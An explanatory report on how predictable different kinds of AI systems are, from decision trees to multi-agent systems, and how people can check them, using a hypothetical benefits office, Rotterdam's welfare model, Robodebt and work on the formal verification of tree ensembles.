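# How predictable AI systems are, from decision trees to multi-agent systems, and how to oversee them

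## Five kinds of AI system and what makes them hard to predict

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems range from a short series of yes-or-no questions to groups of programs that plan work, carry it out and pass the results to one another. A system is predictable to the extent that someone can say beforehand what it will do in a given case and in which cases it will fail. Predictability matters most to the people who approve or supervise a system, because they answer for decisions they do not make themselves. Engineers and auditors have ways of finding failures in every kind of system, from reading a model line by line to simulating a whole group of programs. These methods differ widely in cost and coverage.

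Most AI systems that a public office or a company is likely to encounter fall into five kinds: decision trees, ensembles or neural networks, language models, agents and multi-agent systems. Other divisions are possible. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) puts systems that control physical machines in a separate class.

### How each kind reaches an answer

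A decision tree is a model that reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For a benefit claim, the first question might be whether the household's income is below the limit. Each response leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the answer. People can write such a tree by hand, but more often a program builds it from past cases, choosing at each point the question that best separates, for example, granted claims from refused ones. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. A small tree is what *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls "simulatable", meaning that a person can read the whole tree and work out its output by hand.

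An ensemble combines many models, often hundreds of trees, by adding up their answers or taking a vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it, and the final score is a starting value plus the contribution of every tree, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains. Rotterdam used a model of this type from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and found 500 trees of up to nine questions each, using 315 facts about each person. A neural network multiplies the inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step and repeats this through many layers. It is usually even harder to interpret than 500 trees, because a single weight does not correspond to any rule that a caseworker would recognise.

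A language model is a large neural network that takes in and produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word. It writes an answer by repeating this step, adding each new word to the text before predicting the next. The software usually picks at random among the likely words, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) add that a small change in phrasing can sharply alter the result, and that success on a hard task does not reliably predict success on an easier one.

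An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, acts through software tools and observes the result, until the task is done. The tools might search a register, send a letter or make a payment. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcome back into text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat the loop as the dividing line. A program that calls a language model at fixed points in a fixed order is a workflow, because the programmer has already chosen the steps. ("Plan" here means output that would count as planning if a person had written it.)

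A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, whether by sending messages or by writing to a shared folder. The insurer Allianz launched one in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food spoiled during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents, for planning, security, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit, with a person making the payment decision at the end. Allianz calls all seven "agents", but if they hand work to each other in a fixed order, the system is closer to a workflow. Such designs were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies that year and found that many had several agents but few had deliberately connected them.

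### Predicting an output, anticipating a failure, detecting a failure

Someone can know what a system will do without knowing where it will go wrong. If a decision tree refuses every claim with a blank income field, anyone who has the tree can predict its output. To anticipate the failure, which means identifying a way the system can fail before it has happened in use, they also need to know something that isn't in the tree, which is that some employers report wages late and leave the field blank for eligible people. Detecting the failure, which means noticing that it is happening or has happened, requires something else, such as an appeal or a clerk who re-examines a sample of refusals. If nobody appeals or checks a sample, the tree can go on refusing these people for years.

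A language model can show the reverse pattern. Nobody can say beforehand on which file it will cite the wrong law, but this kind of failure is easy to anticipate because it has happened before. Pan and colleagues recall a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Such errors are also fairly easy to detect, since a clerk can look up the citation. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that reads an appeal file and drafts a ruling for an official to sign. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited an incorrect Nevada law and sometimes left out information from some of the documents. The state agency's director says that both problems are fixed. The omissions seem harder for a reviewer to catch, because a ruling that ignores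 a document can still read well.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the idea of predictability a mathematical form. Let v be the outcome of a case, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p̂ be a forecast of the probability of success. A penalty S grows as the forecast departs from the outcome; one common choice is the squared difference, known as the Brier score. The unpredictability of the system is then the lowest average penalty that any forecaster within a given budget can reach:

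Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], the minimum running over all forecasters p̂ that the budget b allows.

Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of cases and nothing about a case indicates whether it will succeed. The best forecast is a 0.7 chance of success every time, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that fails on every case can be forecast with a penalty of zero, even though it is useless. This is why the paper calls for weighing predictability together with performance.

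Predictability also depends on the budget in the formula, so an engineer with a year of test results can predict a system that a supervisor with an afternoon cannot. The paper imagines six self-driving systems that each have an average performance of 62.5%, a score that hides differences in how predictable their failures are. For one system, the winding of the road is enough to forecast where it will fail. For two others, a forecaster needs to know both the winding and the fog. For another two, neither those two facts nor a simple formula seems to help.

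*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether a system can itself recognise when it is likely to fail. The system is only one of several possible sources of forecasts, and a supervisor may have good reason to want a forecast from another source.

### Three sources of complexity

People call a system complex for at least three different reasons, and a system can have one of them without the others.

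One thing that makes a model hard to predict is its size, meaning how many parts a person would have to read. A decision tree's parts can be counted exactly. A tree of depth d asks at most d questions on any route and has at most 2ᵈ − 1 questions in total, which is the bound *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) gives for an explanation of the whole tree. Explaining a single decision takes at most d questions, and the paper caps its own trees at depth six to keep that explanation short. Every route from the top to a leaf is one if-then rule, so a tree has as many rules as leaves, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes. Each extra level can double the number of questions and the number of rules.

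Another is openness, the range of inputs a system can receive and actions it can take. Rotterdam's model was large but closed, since it took in 315 facts and produced one number. A system that reads letters is far more open. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible letters of 500 words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Open inputs also change after a system has passed its tests. A model tested on letters from people may soon be working on letters from other models. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of public services facing surges of requests that AI had made easy to produce. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

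Components can also interact, meaning that the output of one part changes what another part does. The trees of an ensemble do not interact in this sense after training, since each computes its value separately and the program adds them up. But even fairly simple systems can involve interaction. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the resulting action is wrong, although no component seems to have failed in isolation. When the components are agents, an interaction failure is one that arises from what they do to each other and does not appear when each is tested alone.

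A shallow decision tree has little of anything that makes a system hard to predict. The ensemble and the neural network add size. A language model adds much more size, but its open input is a bigger change for a supervisor. An agent adds open actions, and a multi-agent system adds interaction among agents. The divisions between these steps are not exact, as the technician example shows. An organisation also doesn't always choose which kind of system it runs. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer sends their own agent to deal with a company's agent, the company is running part of a multi-agent system, whether or not it meant to build one.

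### The claims office

We can compare the five kinds of system by imagining each one deciding claims for the same benefits office. The office decides 800 claims a working day, or 200,000 a year, and tolerates one wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions, or 20 a year.

| Version | What happens to a claim | Main source of complexity added |
|---|---|---|
| One tree of depth 5 | At most five yes-or-no questions lead to "grant" or "refuse" | Very little of any |
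| 100 such trees | Each tree gives a value; the program adds the values and compares the total with a threshold | Size |
| A language model | The model takes in the whole file, letters included, and writes a decision | Open inputs, and more size |
| One agent | The agent gathers missing documents, decides the claim and acts on the decision | Open actions |
| Five agents | Separate agents handle intake, documents, eligibility, review and payment | Interaction |

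The single tree has at most 31 questions and 32 leaves, and an official could read all of it in a morning. The 100 trees have up to 3,100 questions and 3,200 leaves. Reading them all would be tedious but possible, and it would not help much in predicting a claim's result, because the result depends on the combination of 100 leaves in which the claim lands. There are up to 32¹⁰⁰ such combinations, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, though a great many can never occur because they require contradictory answers.

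From the language model onwards, nobody can list all the possible inputs, and the office's tolerance starts to look strict. Nevada's contract with Google required nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. At that rate, the claims office would make 20,000 wrong decisions of all kinds a year before any human review. The later versions appeal mostly because they are fast. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company's AI agents in Australia cut the handling time for small claims from around seven days to less than one.

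### Does complexity hide failures, or do other things?

One view holds that failures get harder to find as systems grow more complex, and the table illustrates the reasoning. A reader can check 32 rules but not 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Tests can cover a form with ten boxes but not every letter, and five agents can go wrong together in ways that no test of one agent would reveal. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together. For example, if each of the five agents can hand on any of ten results, there are 100,000 possible sequences, compared with ten for one agent alone.

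However, not every possible outcome is a failure, and a failure that happens often is easy to find no matter how many other outcomes are possible. Extra components can also remove errors. The same guide notes that agents that vote on a decision may correct one another's mistakes, as the trees in an ensemble do. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence that failures in more complex systems take more effort to anticipate or stay hidden for longer, not just a count of possible outcomes.

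A rival view is that openness, stakes and institutions matter more. Stakes are the harm a wrong decision does and who suffers it, which affects how closely anyone checks the system. Institutions are the arrangements for checking: whether it is somebody's job, whether a refused claimant can appeal, and whether anyone acts on the findings. Rotterdam is a clear example. The city's code included a script to test whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among those the model ranked as high risk, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that the script was not used. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before it was put into use. Accounts of how the model's use ended differ. The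 city says that its own assessments uncovered bias and led it to suspend the model, which it put on hold in mid-2021, while the paper credits the Lighthouse Reports investigation and dates the end to 2023.

Someone who blames complexity could reply that the 500 trees made the effect of gender harder to isolate. Lighthouse Reports had to make two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and compare the scores. In a single shallow tree, a question about gender would have been visible. But the newsroom also spent nearly two years obtaining the model and the data, for reasons unrelated to the number of trees.

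The two views partly overlap, because openness is itself one source of complexity. They disagree about whether size and interaction make failures harder to detect when openness, stakes and the quality of checking are equal. If size and interaction do, the five agents should be harder to check than the single tree even in a well-run office. If the rival view is right, a failure could go unnoticed for longer with a depth-5 tree in an office that never re-examines a refusal than with five agents in an office that re-examines a hundred refusals a week.

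## Checking a decision tree, and what the check misses

The depth-5 tree is the only version of the claims office's system that an official can realistically check in full by reading it. The official lists every path from the top question to a leaf, writes each path as a rule, compares the rule with the law and counts the past claims that reached the leaf. A short program can list the paths and count the claims, but comparing the rules with the law takes a person who knows the law.

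### Reading every path

The list of rules covers every possible claim, including kinds that nobody has filed yet, because every claim ends up at some leaf. Any two paths in a tree differ in the answer to at least one question, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) point out in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, so no claim can follow both. The rules therefore sort all possible claims into at most 32 groups.

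Suppose the law grants the benefit to households whose income and savings are both below a limit, and waives the savings limit for carers. Four of the leaves might look like this:

| Rule | Claims last year | Comparison with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Income recorded and below the limit, savings below the limit: grant | 118,000 | Agrees |
| Income recorded and below the limit, savings above the limit, not a carer: refuse | 24,000 | Agrees |
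| Income recorded and below the limit, savings above the limit, carer, under 18: refuse | 40 | Conflicts, because the waiver has no age limit |
| Income not recorded: refuse | 3,000 | The law doesn't mention blank fields |

The rule about young carers produces 40 wrongful refusals a year, twice what the office tolerates. Only one decision in 5,000 is of this kind, so an auditor who samples 500 decisions at random has about a 10% chance of drawing at least one. Someone reading the rules would find the faulty one within a morning, even if no young carer had ever applied.

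The counts help the official decide which doubtful rules to look at first. If a rule applies to 3,000 people a year, it is worth calling to find out why their income is missing. A rule that nobody has reached can wait a little, but it still needs correcting before someone does.

The work grows quickly with depth, because each extra level can double the number of rules. At five minutes a rule, 32 rules take under three hours and the 64 rules of a depth-6 tree take a little over five. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 rules, or about two weeks' work. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 rules, which would take one person roughly fifty years.

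Trees built from real data usually fall far short of these maximums. Izza and colleagues grew trees on public datasets with two programs, one of which they capped at depth six. The other program's largest tree was 46 levels deep on one path but had only 2,429 paths. The uncapped trees were often no more accurate than the capped ones. On a census dataset, the capped program's tree had 42 paths and classified 78% of test cases correctly, while the other program's had 255 paths and classified 73% correctly. On a dataset of printed letters, the capped tree was less accurate, at 58% with 64 paths compared with 68% with 2,429. The programs differ in more than the cap, so these results don't isolate the effect of the depth limit, but an office that wants a readable tree has reason to try a small one before assuming that it needs something bigger.

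### Questions that make no difference

The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent modern tree-growing methods, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability. Izza and colleagues quote that grade and then show that a path can contain questions with no bearing on its answer.

A decision tree might grant an emergency payment to any carer with a low income and to any disabled person with low savings. On one path, the applicant is a carer, does not have a low income, is disabled and has low savings, so the tree grants the payment. The last two answers are enough for the grant. The first two are on the path only because the tree has to put its questions in some order. If the policy had ten such pairs of conditions instead of two, a path could contain twenty questions when two would be enough.

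A program can find the idle questions. It takes one question on the path, lets the answer be anything, and looks for a route to the opposite decision that the remaining answers don't block. If there is none, it drops the question and tries the next, keeping in mind what it has already dropped. For the depth-capped trees this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. (For ensembles, questions of this sort can be computationally hard.)

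Idle questions were common. On average, 32.1% of paths in the capped trees and 46.9% of paths in the others contained at least one. A later paper by the same researchers, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), also reports them in textbook examples and in trees that a program had proved to be the best possible under a penalty on size.

This limitation is fairly mild for an approver. A rule with an idle question in it is still true, so the full list of rules still shows every decision the tree will make. But the idle question can mislead people when the path is used as an explanation. The office might tell a claimant that her income counted against her when it made no difference, or an auditor might see a question about gender and wrongly conclude that it changed the result. Removing the idle questions before anyone reads the rules takes almost no effort.

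### Trees that change when the data change

Breiman also pointed out that a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, which matters more to an office that rebuilds its model every year. When two candidate questions are almost tied, a few altered records can change which one the program chooses. If this happens near the top of the tree, the program chooses all the later questions from differently sorted groups of cases, and the new tree may look nothing like the old one.

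*Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, adds that the different trees perform equally well with enough training data but can vary a lot with little data. More sophisticated ways of building the tree don't seem to solve the problem. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) found that errors added to the training data had similar effects on a method that optimises the whole tree and on the usual method, which picks one question at a time. Stability also doesn't prove that a tree is good. In the same simulations, trees built from 100 or 200 cases were more stable but less accurate than trees built from 500.

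So an approval applies to only one tree, and a rebuilt tree needs a new check. The office can shorten that check by comparing the trees' decisions instead of their diagrams. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes a measure called semantic stability, the share of cases on which two trees give the same answer. If last year's tree and this year's agree on 99.9% of claims, they still disagree on 200 claims a year, ten times the number of wrongful refusals the office tolerates. The new tree won't be wrong on all of them, but an official can read all 200. A tree that people write by hand from the law avoids the problem because it has no training data.

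Instability also weakens any conclusion readers draw about the world from a tree. If last year's top question was about rent and this year's is about age, neither tree is good evidence that rent or age causes anything.

### What is not in the tree

Some failures can't be found by reading the tree's rules. One cause is training a program to predict the wrong thing. A program that learns from past decisions learns to predict what officials decided, which may differ from what the law required. If officials wrongly refused self-employed people for years, the new tree will probably refuse them too. Counting the past cases at that leaf would then make the error look correct, because nearly all of them would agree with the tree.

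Checking the tree also doesn't reveal bad input data. The rule "refuse if income is above the limit" is correct, but it can give a wrong result if the income figure is wrong. The rule doesn't show where the figure came from, what period it covers or how often it is out of date. To find out, the official has to trace some claims back to the payslips.

Anyone who reads a decision tree will see any question about a protected trait such as race or gender, but people who see only material about a model can miss even crude discrimination. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everybody else would pass, a rule that can be written as a tree with two questions. The 83 participants never saw the rule. They saw eight candidates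 with the model's predictions, and some also saw accurate but unhelpful extras such as charts of the candidates' grades. Participants who got all the extras agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Nobody fully worked out the rule. The displayed accuracy of 93.7% may have sounded impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

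That result is a good reason to give approvers the rules themselves rather than a dashboard about them. But approvers who read the rules can still miss stand-ins, which are facts that carry much the same information as a protected trait. Part-time work can stand in for gender, and a postcode for ethnic origin. A question about part-time work looks harmless, and to find out whether it is, the office needs to know the gender of at least a sample of claimants and compare wrongful refusals between the groups at each leaf of the tree.

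A tree can also go out of date because the people who apply have changed. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether people can spot a model that suits the wrong population. They trained some models on Airbnb prices in New York and others on prices in Los Angeles, then scored all of them on New York listings, where the Los Angeles models did worse. The 796 participants saw charts of the features that most influenced two models' predictions and had to pick the more accurate model. They chose correctly 50.9% or 54.2% of the time with simple weighted-sum models, depending on the type, and 54.8% of the time with charts of random numbers, so the true weights helped them no more than made-up ones. The participants were novices looking at bar charts, and a housing expert might have done better.

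Counts of the claims reaching each leaf are more useful than the tree's rules for detecting a change in population. If a leaf's share of claims rises from 2% to 6%, something has changed, and an official can investigate the cause.

Readers may also draw conclusions that a tree doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people accurate explanations of a decision tree or a similarly simple model and asked what followed from them. The formats that people understood best, such as a chart ranking the inputs by importance, were also the ones they most often over-read. Participants who over-read an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Displays of the model's own structure were harder to understand but misled fewer people, which is mildly encouraging for an office that works from the full list of rules.

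### Catching mistakes in a model that people can read

Many offices rely on a person to check each decision and stop the bad ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do this better when they can see inside the model. They ran four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online.

The participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Some had a version that used two facts, and others had one that used eight. The apartments and the predicted prices were the same in nearly every comparison, so any difference in behaviour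 came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's price far too high.

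People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-fact model with its weights hidden, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. If seeing the weights had made no difference, a gap that large would have occurred by chance about three times in a thousand.

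A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. But the effect was limited to the strangest apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts in both experiments.

The third experiment changed the order, so that a thousand people estimated all twelve prices on their own before they saw the model. The harm from seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants got a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people did worse again if they saw the weights, but with it, there was no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the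 unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to the model's price, which they had just worked out themselves.

The experiments may not fully apply to the claims office, because the model wasn't a decision tree, the participants weren't professionals, and a path of five questions might distract a reviewer less than a table of weights. Transparency also helped the researchers anticipate a failure. They could read the model's weights and see that it overvalued bathrooms, so they could design apartments that would fool it. The participants had the same weights in front of them but were worse at detecting the failure. An approver with a morning to think is more like the researchers, while a clerk with 800 claims a day is more like the participants.

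Later studies mostly had similar results, although none repeated the experiment exactly. Dinu and colleagues found no sign that showing fewer facts helped people identify the better model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. Seeing the model's logic didn't significantly affect whether they used the model or how accurate they were, but the study didn't test whether they could catch large mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues describe the closest match, an experiment with 257 medical students, in *AI Transparency Paradox*. Explanations raised the students' diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive in both cases.

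The experiments suggest two easy precautions for an office that keeps a human reviewer. The reviewer can form a view of the claim before seeing the tree's answer, and the software can flag claims with unusual combinations of facts.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used a much simpler rule than the claims office's tree. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported at the time, and the person didn't produce payslips or other proof, the scheme could raise a debt.

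Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. Averaging her A$13,000 over the full year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate that she was overpaid A$175 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit, and would bill her A$2,275 even though she owes nothing.

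Her case was typical. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time jobs. Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody on these benefits who had any income earned a completely steady amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The averaging was also illegal. The Royal Commission found that the scheme broke the income calculation rules of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

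The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as reported in Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That comes to around A$4,000 per person. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. By the end of 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, and public criticism was heavy. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected the use of averaging in many cases. Several oversight agencies also looked into the scheme, but it continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's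 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Its 57 recommendations suggest where the warnings were missed. The report recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. Because officials had left legal advice in draft, it recommended that departments finish such advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings on social security. Without a system for identifying such rulings, the agency could lose one person's case and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. The commission also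 called for better ways for frontline staff to raise problems, and for a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

Robodebt is therefore only partial evidence against the view that simplicity makes failures visible. The rule could be described in one sentence, and anyone who knew it and compared it with the Act could find the fault, as several people did. The claims office makes the same comparison for each leaf, and a neural network would have made it much harder. But simplicity didn't get the fault corrected, and the rule did harm for more than four years, mostly in full view of critics. Simplicity also gave little protection to people who received a notice and had no idea how the agency had reached the figure.

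One recommendation is that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. In this case, though, the department's own lawyers had read the rules before the first notice went out.

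## Proving properties of ensembles and neural networks

An official can compare one small decision tree with the law rule by rule, but nobody can usefully do that with 100 trees or a neural network. Instead, the office can specify something the model should never do and run a program that searches for a case where the model does it. If the program shows that no such case exists, the office has a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

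### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose the model has granted a claim from someone with a stated income of 19,900, and the office wants to know whether an error of up to 1% in that figure could turn the approval into a refusal. Is there an income x′ between 19,701 and 20,099 for which f(x′) = refuse, where f is the model and all the other facts stay the same? Any such income is a counterexample. A program called a solver searches for one. It may find a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it, or prove that none exists. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

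A model with two small trees illustrates this. It adds the trees' values and grants the claim if the total is zero or more.

| | Lower leaf | Upper leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | Income up to 20,000: +4 | Income above 20,000: −1 |
| Tree B | Income up to 19,800: −2 | Income above 19,800: +3 |

At 19,900 the total is 7, so the model grants the claim. The possible combinations of leaves give totals of 2, 7 and 2, so every income in the range leads to a grant. The solver has proved this without trying the incomes one by one. A cruder check that added up the worst leaf of each tree would get −3 and wrongly indicate a possible refusal, because no income is both above 20,000 and at most 19,800.

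*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to many trees and many inputs. Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for every input. Leaves from different trees can apply to the same claim only if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has some region in common. A solver can therefore build combinations one tree at a time and drop a combination as soon as two of its boxes don't overlap.

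In every sensible model, a 1% change in income can flip some claim, because somebody always has an income just under the limit, so the office would learn little by checking for this. It would learn more by checking whether a lower income can ever turn a grant into a refusal, or whether changing only the recorded gender can ever change a decision. Lighthouse Reports tested something like the gender question on Rotterdam's model, but only for the people in the training data. A proof would cover every possible combination of facts, although it would not reveal whether other facts act as stand-ins for gender.

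A proof also can't correct a bad property. A solver could have proved that Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes exactly as its designers intended.

### Why nobody can read 100 trees

The office's 100 trees contain up to 3,100 questions. Suppose each question is whether one of ten inputs is above some value, and the questions are spread evenly over the inputs. Each input then has 310 split points, which divide its range into 311 intervals. The possible claims therefore fall into as many as 311¹⁰ cells, or about 8.5 × 10²⁴.

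The model gives the same answer throughout a cell, so a full list of cells and their answers would describe it completely, as the 32 rules describe the single tree. This list is much shorter than the list of 10¹⁵⁰ leaf combinations, but a computer that checked a billion cells a second would still need about 270 million years to get through it.

The question about one claimant's income involves far fewer cells, at most 311, because only one input varies. If the person's savings can vary too, there are at most 96,721, which a computer can still check almost at once. Checking every cell becomes difficult when many inputs vary together, as they do in the gender question, which covers every possible claimant.

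### How hard the question is for each model

A model is robust on a given case if no change to the case within a stated size can flip the model's answer. For a single decision tree, Chen and colleagues calculate how much the case would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite answer, then take the smallest of these changes. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of questions and leaves.

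Chen and colleagues, citing Kantchelian and colleagues, report that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is also NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

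NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Chen and colleagues show that an exact check of K trees, with at most n leaves each and d inputs, takes on the order of nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ steps, whichever is smaller. Two trees of depth 5, for example, have at most 32² = 1,024 pairs of leaves to check.

For large ensembles, they also offer a faster method that gives a cautious estimate. It may fail to certify a safe case, but it never certifies an unsafe one. They tried it on an ensemble of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits and was trained to resist small changes. The method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around ten minutes for an exact solver, and certified that 78% of the test images would be classified correctly under any pixel changes within the allowed range. At those speeds, the claims office could check a day's 800 claims in under three hours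 with the cautious method, but would need more than five days with the exact one. The office's trees would probably be easier to check, since a claim has ten inputs and an image of a digit has 784.

Robustness is only one of the questions an approver might ask, and the ranking of models depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, linear models (weighted sums with a threshold) and neural networks in 2020. Networks were never easier than the other two. But finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is quick for a linear model and NP-complete for a tree. Counting how many ways of filling in the missing facts would lead to a grant is quick for a tree and hard for a linear model. (The program that removes idle questions from a path avoids this difficulty because it stops when nothing more can go, and the set it ends up with needn't be the smallest.)

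Combining simple models can also make it hard to find the smallest set of facts that decides the output, which is easy for a single linear model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that five linear models are enough to cause this. A customer of a scoring system built from five weighted sums may therefore have trouble getting a short, complete explanation, even though the system is small.

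### What changed in October 2026

NP-completeness doesn't imply that verifying an ensemble or a network must take exponential time, meaning time that multiplies with each added input or unit. Claims that it must have usually relied on a separate conjecture from 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every method of solving a problem called 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, when each condition is an "or" of three yes-or-no variables or their opposites.

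OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm found by AI, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

and the exponent grows more slowly than n itself. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

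The NP-completeness results for ensembles and networks still hold, because they never relied on the hypothesis. P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions, is also still open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The new algorithm doesn't automatically speed up other NP-complete problems. For example, it doesn't improve on existing methods for planning a travelling salesman's route, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating verification questions may well add too many variables too.

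*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many conclusions about hard problems that were based on the refuted hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker conjecture that is still plausible.

The refutation makes no practical difference to an office that wants to verify a model this year. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility whenever there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which includes every problem that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the threshold for Anthropic's approach, but still finds no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method that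 turns each dead end in the search into a new condition, so the solver avoids similar dead ends later.

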